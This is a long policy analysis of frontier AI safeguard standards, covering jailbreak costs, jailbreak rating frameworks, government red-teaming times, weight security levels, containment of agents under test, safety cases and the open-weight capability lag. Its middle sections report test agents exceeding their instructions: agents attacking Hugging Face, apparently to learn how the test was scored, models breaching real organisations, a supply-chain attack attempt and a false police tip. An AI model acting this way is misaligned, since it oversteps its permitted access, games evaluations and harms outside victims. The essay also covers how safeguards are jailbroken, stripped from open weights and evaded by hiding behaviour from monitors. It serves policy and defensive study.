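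This reasoning holds only if the weaker model's advice is good enough to help an attacker. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so its results don't show how much real help $102 would buy. The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which took a team of specialists to build.

### What the Minimal Standard requires

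FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, together with the leaderboard. The standard aims to raise the lowest models rather than to certify the best ones. It has one pass condition, which contains five requirements:

- The developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards. FAR.AI means defences that other developers have already described in public and run in their own products, so meeting the standard requires no new research.
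- The safeguards must withstand the techniques on FAR.AI's list, including combinations of them. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies are not on the list yet.
- They must stop both known jailbreaks and "readily discoverable" ones, which a cheap automated search could find.
- No such jailbreak may reliably obtain operational help, meaning specific guidance that someone could act on. In the leaderboard's tests, "reliably" means on at least 75 percent of a domain's requests.
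- The condition applies to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons that could cause mass casualties, and to cyber attacks.

To reach this level, FAR.AI also recommends that developers monitor the model's reasoning and its internal activity, filter requests and answers separately, train the model to put the developer's rules above a user's instructions, and test combinations of jailbreaks. A company can meet the standard some other way.

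The 75 percent threshold is lenient. A jailbreak that got answers to 70 percent of an attacker's questions would not count, even if those answers included the ones that mattered most. That is acceptable in a minimum standard, and FAR.AI says clearly that passing doesn't make a model secure. The standard's main value is that when a model fails, its developer can't claim the problem is unsolved, because a competitor has already solved it.

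FAR.AI suggests that governments use the standard when buying AI services or deciding which models to test more closely. Auditors might also need a similar standard, because an Illinois law will soon require outside auditors to evaluate developers' safety practices, according to WIRED.

### Grading jailbreaks by what they add

Companies also need to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for this purpose. It gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*:

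| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

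The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Capability gain counts most, and it limits how far the other scores can move the rating. Fixing a famous, easy-to-use jailbreak won't prevent much harm if the jailbreak only gets a model to do what criminals can already buy elsewhere. Anthropic, which published a similar draft scale in July, gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious at that time if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, and Anthropic would not score it on anything else.

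This moving baseline is sensible for setting priorities, but it would be a problem in a release standard. If Grok will already do something for $206, a jailbreak that gets Claude to do the same thing adds little and would get a low score. The score would fall further as models with weak safeguards spread, even though the public would be no safer. If a standard used these ratings to decide whether a model was fit for release, developers would benefit from their rivals' weak safeguards. A release standard would need a fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biology.

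The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks so far. Capability gain is harder to score for biology because nobody can safely test a weapon design. There is also no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which makes seven recommendations for a common standard.

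### How long government testers needed

UK AISI employs specialists to attack safeguards, so its results cover the skilled attackers that FAR.AI's random search leaves out. It often records how long the specialists take.

The best safeguards improved quickly in 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, for certain kinds of request, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as a model released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, reports an improvement of the same size, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Protection was uneven. A jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. General ability explained less than 10 percent of the difference in how well models resisted attack, so Davies credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

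The AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year its testers took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

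GPT-5.5 resisted 1,500 simple attacks, and FAR.AI's two searches found no universal jailbreak for it, but a few specialists broke its safeguards in less than a working day. GPT-5.6 shows the same gap between simple and specialist attacks. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and fixed those specific attacks, and FAR.AI tested the model after the repairs.

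The times from 2025 and 2026 don't show a clear trend, because the testers and their tools improved along with the safeguards and the tests covered different domains. Six hours in 2026 could therefore reflect a better defence than seven hours in 2025. To find out whether safeguards are improving faster than attackers, a government would have to give teams of similar skill the same number of hours on each new model and publish how many succeeded.

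### Whether beatable safeguards are worth having

Critics can fairly question the value of certifying safeguards that experts beat every time. A certificate might even do harm if it persuaded governments that a dangerous model was safe to release.

Supporters reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbeatable to stop most people. Few would-be attackers have the skills of UK AISI's staff, and many would give up or settle for something less destructive. Delay also gives the company time to notice the attempts, because it can see the dangerous request in each one that fails.

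The risk of detection could add to a model's protection. As a rough illustration, suppose an attacker has to try 20 jailbreaks on a weak model and 330 on a strong one, in line with FAR.AI's random search, and tests each with eight dangerous requests. If each request had a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting the attacker caught (an invented figure), the overall chance would be about 15 percent on the weak model and 93 percent on the strong one. FAR.AI's prices don't include this risk, so they may understate the protection that a well-monitored model provides.

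The calculation assumes that the company is watching and can identify the user. An attacker who spreads the requests over many stolen accounts is harder to catch. A standard could have officials test this by posing as attackers on the live service and recording how soon the company reacts.

Deterrence also fails once someone shares a working jailbreak, because the next attacker doesn't have to search for one. How quickly the developer fixes the jailbreak then matters more than how hard it was to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak after they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A release standard could require every developer to have such a programme and set a deadline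 for repairs.

The reply is convincing for amateurs, who have little money and leave obvious traces. It is much weaker for a state or a well-funded group, which could easily afford $14,200 and hire people who know how to avoid attention. A safeguard on a public model mainly delays these attackers, who may also be the best able to use what a model tells them.

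## Whether the requirement should apply at release or earlier

A safeguards test at release protects the public from people who misuse a model through its official service. By then the developer has usually had the trained model for weeks or months, often in versions with no safeguards. People who want the standard to apply earlier argue that the danger begins once training has given the model its abilities. A thief could copy the weights before release, and a model under test could reach computers outside the company.

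*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay from 2026, describes the model versions a company may keep for its own use. Staff use models without refusal training for research and safety tests. They train some copies to cheat or deceive so they can study the behaviour, and others on biological data to find out how dangerous the model could become in someone else's hands. The company may never check some of these versions against its thresholds, because it doesn't plan to release them.

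A standard that applied only at release would miss internal models, as some existing rules do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California and EU law, mainly covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, to address the risk that a model evades human oversight.

Developers also have to filter data before training. If a reviewer finds at release that the model can provide too much hazardous information, the developer has to rely on other safeguards or train the model again.

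### Five levels of weight security

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it would probably stop from stealing the weights. RAND describes each kind of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Google DeepMind has since used the grades in its safety framework.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough resources | Typical measures |
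|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step logins, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted weights that never leave company servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few staff with access, checks on those staff |
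| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading hacking organisations, such as state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Computers that run only approved programs, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest of those organisations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, purpose-built hardware, strict control of suppliers |

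A limit on outgoing data helps prevent theft of a model's weights because the weights are so large. If a model took up two terabytes and its servers could send out only ten gigabytes a day (both figures are invented), a thief would need 200 days to copy it. The limit would barely affect a few hundred employees using the model, because the answers they receive are tiny by comparison. It would be harder to apply to a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the limit is easiest to impose before release.

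The security levels assume that people do most of the attacker's work. If AI lets ten criminals do what once took a hundred, a company could fall from SL4 to SL3 even if its defenses stayed the same. A standard based on these levels would therefore need regular tests against attackers who use current models.

### How secure the companies are

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals but not states. This is one author's judgement, and no inspector has confirmed it. The paper also finds that companies say little about how they would protect models above OpenAI's High level. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run. It also describes limits on outgoing data, but these are enforced through the network, while SL4 calls for hardware.

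In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The group used the model without copying its weights, so this was a less serious failure than a theft, but Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from the public did not stop outsiders from using it.

The essay proposes that any internal model more dangerous than the company's best public one should have at least SL4 protection. A state that stole a model would already have its own weapons scientists and hackers, so the main misuse risk is that it could pass the weights to an armed group or lose them to another thief. SL4 would also make research harder, since staff would have fewer tools and would need permission for more of what they do.

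RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 with 2024 technology, and that doing so would take new research and help from governments. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has been working out what SL5 would require. A standard that required SL5 today would in effect ban the models it covered, so SL4 is a more realistic requirement.

### What agents did under test in 2026

In the July test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR thinks the main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

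Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

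Nobody had told the models to attack these organisations, so neither case was misuse. The incidents are still relevant to when a standard should apply, because the victims were exposed to the models' hacking abilities during testing, when safeguards added for release would not have protected them. A thief could also use the same weaknesses, such as an open connection or a carelessly stored password, as easily as an agent could.

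A release standard might make accidental model escapes more common, because it would require developers to test models with their safeguards removed. An escape could do the most damage during these tests, so the standard should also set containment requirements for them.

Models can also exceed their instructions during government tests. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute later studied why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs with its cyber filters off, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in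 UK government tests* (2026). The more capable model exceeded its instructions more often, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The Mitiga executive counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, while his own tally is over 80. About half of the incidents reached someone outside the company. He sells security services, so his tally is best treated as a rough estimate, but he cites specific delays. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that a model had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

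None of these incidents involved biology, and an escaped AI agent would still need a laboratory to cause biological harm. For biological misuse, the case for earlier rules depends mostly on the risk of theft and the need to filter data before training.

### Ten American practices

The US government's answer came on 16 October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

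- **Prepare:** build technical controls (1), and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond (2).
- **Detect:** monitor agents for unexpected activity (3), and test and protect the monitors themselves (4).
- **Respond:** keep and analyse the evidence (5), and shut the activity down (6).
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting any agents (7).
- **Report:** coordinate with those affected (8), notify the government (9), and share information with the public (10).

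The first practice is most detailed on containment. An agent should have only the access its task requires and connect only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. Developers should pay special attention to any route for copying the weights, and expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". After an incident, the developer can replay what the agent did to check that the new controls would have caught it. The developer should also avoid teaching the model to hide its behaviour, which could happen if training penalised only what monitors detected.

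The National Law Review also reports a recommendation that developers assess the risk before a training run or test and start only when senior leaders are satisfied. This is the closest the document comes to a requirement that applies before release, though the company's own leaders would decide whether to proceed.

The practices don't amount to a misuse standard. NIST, NSA and CISA define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. If an intruder hijacks the agent, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the definition excludes them. The Mitiga executive objects because the victim suffers the same damage either way. Limits on network access and on copying weights would still hinder a thief as well as an agent. NIST is also considering a separate part of its main incident guide for misuse and malfunction,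 according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

CISA aims the guidance particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing test environments. The guidance is voluntary, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect it to become the benchmark for judging whether a company took reasonable care. A developer that skipped the practices and then harmed someone might have to explain in court why it skipped them.

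### Britain's programme

Four days earlier, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had announced a similar effort. UK AISI thinks that capabilities have outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk and that risks now appear during development. It wants to work with developers on better practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not seeking to make them mandatory.

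Incident reporting may become mandatory first. On the same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He left open which organisations would have to report.

Incident reports help other developers avoid the same mistake, but they come too late for the first victim. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, responded to the incidents by saying that detection after the fact would not be enough and calling for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the start.

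### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI would go further and ask for a written safety argument before training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers should also explain why a system is safe enough to develop.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier *reinforcement learning* run, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities are harder to predict than faults in an aircraft or a reactor.

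Under its first guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, contain it securely, and monitor it while it trains. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives examples, including records that an agent can't alter and an alarm that pauses the run and calls a staff member.

Before training, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do, so an argument that it won't be dangerous is weak. An argument that containment would hold even if the model turned out to be dangerous is easier to test. OpenAI said in November that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If they fail, that is good evidence that containment would hold against those models, but weaker evidence that it would hold against a stronger one the company is about to train.

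The word "continuing" also matters because reinforcement learning usually follows a longer stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text, including any biology the developer hasn't removed. A safety case written between the two stages could prevent accidents with agents, but it would come too late to decide what dangerous knowledge to leave out of that text.

### The case against earlier rules

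A rule about training restricts what scientists may try before anyone knows the result, whereas a rule about release restricts a product. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry about this kind of overreach in policy on the automation of AI research, though they support some preparation for it. They would limit any intervention to activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and they want to avoid rules that penalise the more careful developers or create a regulator that others could misuse. A duty to protect weights fits these limits quite well, and much better than a licence to train, since theft is irreversible and companies already have reason to guard their secrets.

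Rules that apply before release are also harder to write. Everyone can see when a company releases a model, but training has no equally clear point at which to require a review. A developer trains for months, saves many intermediate versions, changes its methods and trains again. If every version needed a review, the reviewers would have little time for the dangerous ones. If only large runs needed one, a small amount of extra training could make an existing model more dangerous without triggering the rule. Officials would also have to rely on the company's own records, or on evaluators working inside it, to know that a run had happened.

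The third objection is that strict controls may delay the tests that reveal danger. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its August incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its testing only at the end of September, after it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. OpenAI began releasing Astra during the pause, though the institute could still test the model in simulations.

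OpenAI's own controls caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covers. Even then, the company allows up to 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the agent. An agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, so spending less on monitoring would probably reduce protection.

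Containment can also make a test less realistic. UK AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it. An offline test is safer, but it may underestimate what the model could do for an attacker who is online.

These burdens are serious, but the pauses are only partly evidence against early rules. UK AISI and OpenAI stopped work because their agents had done things nobody intended. Better controls beforehand would still have cost money, but they might have prevented the emergency. The burden is harder to justify for a small independent tester that can't afford an isolated network. A strict rule could leave most of the dangerous testing to developers unless governments provided secure facilities for others.

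The best case for applying the requirement before release is for a narrow rule. Developers could be required to protect the weights of any model that might exceed a threshold and to keep its tests contained, but they would not need permission to train it.

### Evidence that would move each side

The dispute about theft is the easiest to test. A government could hire a team with the resources of an SL4 attacker to try to copy a harmless file the size of a model's weights from each leading developer. If several attempts failed, supporters of earlier rules would have less reason to fear theft before release. A standard that began only at release would be hard to defend if a much cheaper team succeeded.

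Independent investigators could use the records of the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped to check which of the ten American practices would have stopped each one. If the practices would have stopped most of the escapes, that would be strong evidence for applying them during development. If most of the agents would have escaped anyway, critics could reasonably object to the cost, although supporters might conclude that the controls should be stricter.

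The claim that controls slow testing also needs measuring. UK AISI could publish how long a full set of cyber evaluations took before and after its changes, and whether a model scores lower without internet access. A delay of a few days would weaken the objection considerably, but a delay of months or a large drop in measured ability would be a good reason to exempt some tests or build special facilities for them.

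A lack of known thefts would be weak evidence that models are safe before release, since developers have taken months to discover what their own agents did. Reports of near misses would be more informative, but only if every developer had to make them, because under a voluntary system the company that reports most honestly may look the least secure.

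## How soon the same capability becomes available without safeguards

A model's safeguards stop protecting the public once an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The attacker could use a poorly protected hosted model or a stolen copy, but the most dependable source is an open-weight model of equal ability. The *lag* is the time between the first closed model to reach a given level of ability and the first open-weight model to match it.

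All three views depend on the lag before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. This lag limits how long a release gate can protect anyone and makes up most of the adaptation buffer that defenders want to use. People who favour open release think the lag is too short for restrictions to achieve much. Their argument weakens as the lag grows, from nearly right at two weeks to clearly wrong at ten years.

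### Measuring the lag

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model released by then and found the latest date on which no closed model was clearly better. On average, that date was four months before the day in question.

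The "clearly better" test is generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson re-estimated them many times from resampled results, and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Even six months may be too low an estimate of the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private tests often use open models hosted by outside companies, and a poor set-up could make the models look worse than they are.

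In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber ability, testing two Chinese models on 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On the 32-step simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed.

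Three other estimates use different scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a cyber version of Epoch's index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figures, based on the number of days until open models reached earlier frontier scores.

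| Estimate (2026) | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | General ability, best open models since January | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 93 days and 177 days |

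None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. The biological lag could be shorter, since much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, or longer if open developers filter that knowledge out. A testing institute could measure it fairly cheaply by giving the same private biology questions to closed and open models from the past two years, with their refusals removed. The closest substitute at present is a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which only slightly resembles helping a novice at a laboratory bench. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on that test.

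### Whether open models caught up with Mythos

A lag estimate shows the age of the model that an open model has matched, but not when an open model will match today's best one. AISI said in July that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April.

GLM-5.3 is the first evidence of how soon a similar capability becomes available without safeguards. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for a planned two weeks of safety work, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). If it kept to that schedule, the weights came out about 143 days after the Mythos announcement. When Anthropic tested both models on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3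 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. Lee and Barry's broader index puts GLM-5.3 further behind. Open models also do worse on longer and less familiar work. The testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. In the harder scenario, a DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's restricted model met 27, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model, so an attacker could afford several DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with OpenAI's model.

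The security firm Hacktron found a wider gap when it gave five models a working attack on PHP, software that runs much of the web, and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of a real system. Hacktron's *php2shell* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. GLM-5.3 had not succeeded after 20 hours, and two other open models never completed the first step. This was only one task, and Hacktron is in the security business, but the finding is consistent with the Vals result. The lag for the hardest attacks may well be longer than the averages in the table.

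### What shortens the lag and what lengthens it

A developer can catch up by *distillation*, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of requests. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation may also explain why some open models are weak at hacking. UK AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at building attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason. If a public model refuses to write attacks, a developer distilling it gets few examples of attacks to train on. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

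Fast progress has explanations other than copying. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest is that Z.ai, founded in 2019, is very good at building AI models and has been doing it longer than almost anyone.

Matching an existing model also takes less computation over time, which shortens the lag. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, though it labels that figure speculative. Less than six months later, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 after roughly a tenth as much training computation. Models of a given ability also come to need less hardware to run. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If someone stole a frontier model, they would have its capabilities without any lag.

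Followers progress more slowly when they lack computing power or the data that closed developers keep private. Slowing them is one purpose of US limits on chip exports to China. The largest influence on the lag between closed and open-weight models may be whether followers release their weights at all. Alibaba and Meta built their reputations on open weights, but they offer Qwen3-Max and Muse Spark, respectively, only as hosted models. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek also stopped releasing weights, the lag would grow sharply even if their models kept improving at the same rate.

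### How much time a review and staged access would add

Suppose a developer has a model ready to release, but a government first reviews it for 30 days and vetted defenders then have exclusive access for 60 days (an invented figure). If open-weight developers need to learn from the public model's answers to catch up, their equivalent will appear 90 days later than it otherwise would, but if they rely on their own research, the wait won't delay them.

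| Time from the planned release to an open equivalent | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open developers need the public model | 210 days | 300 days |
| Open developers catch up independently | 120 days | 210 days |

Defenders get the model after the review, so they have 30 days less than these totals, or between 90 and 270 days.

The Mythos case suggests that the lower row is closer to the truth, because GLM-5.3 arrived within five months even though Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. This evidence is inconclusive, since Z.ai could have learned from public models in the meantime. Researchers could settle the question by comparing the lag behind withheld models with the lag behind models released immediately to the public.

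Ninety days is enough to patch much of the affected software. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws they did fix. Users then have to install the patch. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of those being exploited, and that about 8 percent remained open after a year. By those figures, half of the affected systems would be patched about 69 days after a defender reported a flaw.

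Researchers conventionally give a software maker up to 90 days to issue a patch, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. That alone could use up the shortest window. On 2 November, 209 days into Project Glasswing, Anthropic's ledger listed 4 percent of the reported open-source flaws as fixed, though many of the reports were recent. Even the 300-day total is too short for the last 8 percent of systems in Verizon's data. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that installing a patch can mean taking a system offline and checking that nothing breaks, and that most attacks use flaws that already have a fix.

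Slow installation of updates matters more now that models can turn a published fix into an attack. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Open models can now do some of this too. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each.

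None of the totals is long enough to develop a vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 330 days, and the previous record, for mumps, was about four years. The G7's 100-day target would fit, but it is still only a goal. The comparison also overstates how much the time would help, because developers can't start on a vaccine for a new pathogen until they know what it is. Before an attack, they could use the time only for general preparation, such as work on vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses.

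### Why safeguards on open weights come off

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the safety training built into them, but doesn't have to run the filters and monitors that protect the hosted version, which are separate programs on the developer's servers. Z.ai said it had used both kinds of safeguard for GLM-5.3, training it to reject malicious tasks and adding systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

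Safety training is easy to undo. It changes how the model responds to dangerous requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can change the responses again. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less and still did most ordinary tasks normally. Often they didn't need to alter it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers just asked again. Users can even weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to harmless work, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

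### Filtering data and resisting tampering

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data resists tampering better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps on 300 million *tokens* (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities.

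The experiment's models had 6.9 billion parameters, while leading open models have hundreds of billions or more. A larger model might infer the missing knowledge from the data that remains. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it. Filtering therefore protects best against a novice who doesn't know what to look for, and less well against a trained biologist with access to the literature. It is less promising for cyber than for biology.

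Other researchers have tried to make safeguards *tamper-resistant* by training a model so that later attempts to retrain it fail. An early method from 2024 appeared to withstand hundreds of steps of hostile training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* then showed that small changes to the attack, sometimes just a different random seed, could break this kind of protection. The method may still make retraining harder for an amateur, but a release standard shouldn't rely on it until independent attackers have tried hard to defeat it.

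Before release, a developer can also estimate the worst case by training a copy of its model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, focusing on biology and cyber. The copy was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model and only slightly ahead of existing open models in biology, so OpenAI published the weights. For open weights, this is a much better test than checking whether the model refuses, because it measures the capability a determined user would have after removing the safeguards.

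### Rules between open and closed

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that would require developers to show more evidence of safety before sharing more capable models more widely. A simple version would allow open release below a threshold and restrict it above. If the threshold were based on computing power, it would miss important models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5. Epoch estimates that V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and K2.5 took less. Basing the threshold on measured ability would include these models, provided the testers first tried to remove the safeguards, as OpenAI did.

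Another rule would let a developer publish a model that adds little to what people can already download. This avoids pointless restrictions, but without a fixed baseline the permitted level of danger can keep rising, because each slightly more dangerous release becomes the standard for judging the next.

The third option is to delay release. Z.ai held its weights back for two weeks, which may have been the first time a Chinese developer publicly gave safety as its reason for doing so, according to a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Maintainers take about two weeks to write a patch, so a delay of that length leaves almost no time to install one. Toner reports that some people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want delays of a year or two. That would allow time for most patching, but the model would be far out of date when it was released, and its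 users would probably switch to a rival that hadn't waited.

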